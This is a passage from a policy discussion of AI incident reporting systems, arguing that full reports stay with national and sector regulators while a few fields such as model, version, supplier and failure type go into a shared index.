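The best design also depends on the system's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists purpose as the first of seven design choices. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. During an outage, an operator needs to reach its supplier more than it needs an international database, whereas a regulator looking for a rare fault needs consistent records over several years.

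A practical arrangement would therefore leave full reports with national and sector regulators, which know the operators and can investigate. The regulators would copy a few fields to a shared index, including the model and version, the supplier, the type of failure and the date. If analysts saw a possible pattern in the index, they could ask the regulators involved for more detail. Suppliers would send urgent warnings directly to their customers. The countries that have signed the Paris Call could begin most of this, but they would first have to require companies to name the model and version, which the OECD's form leaves optional.
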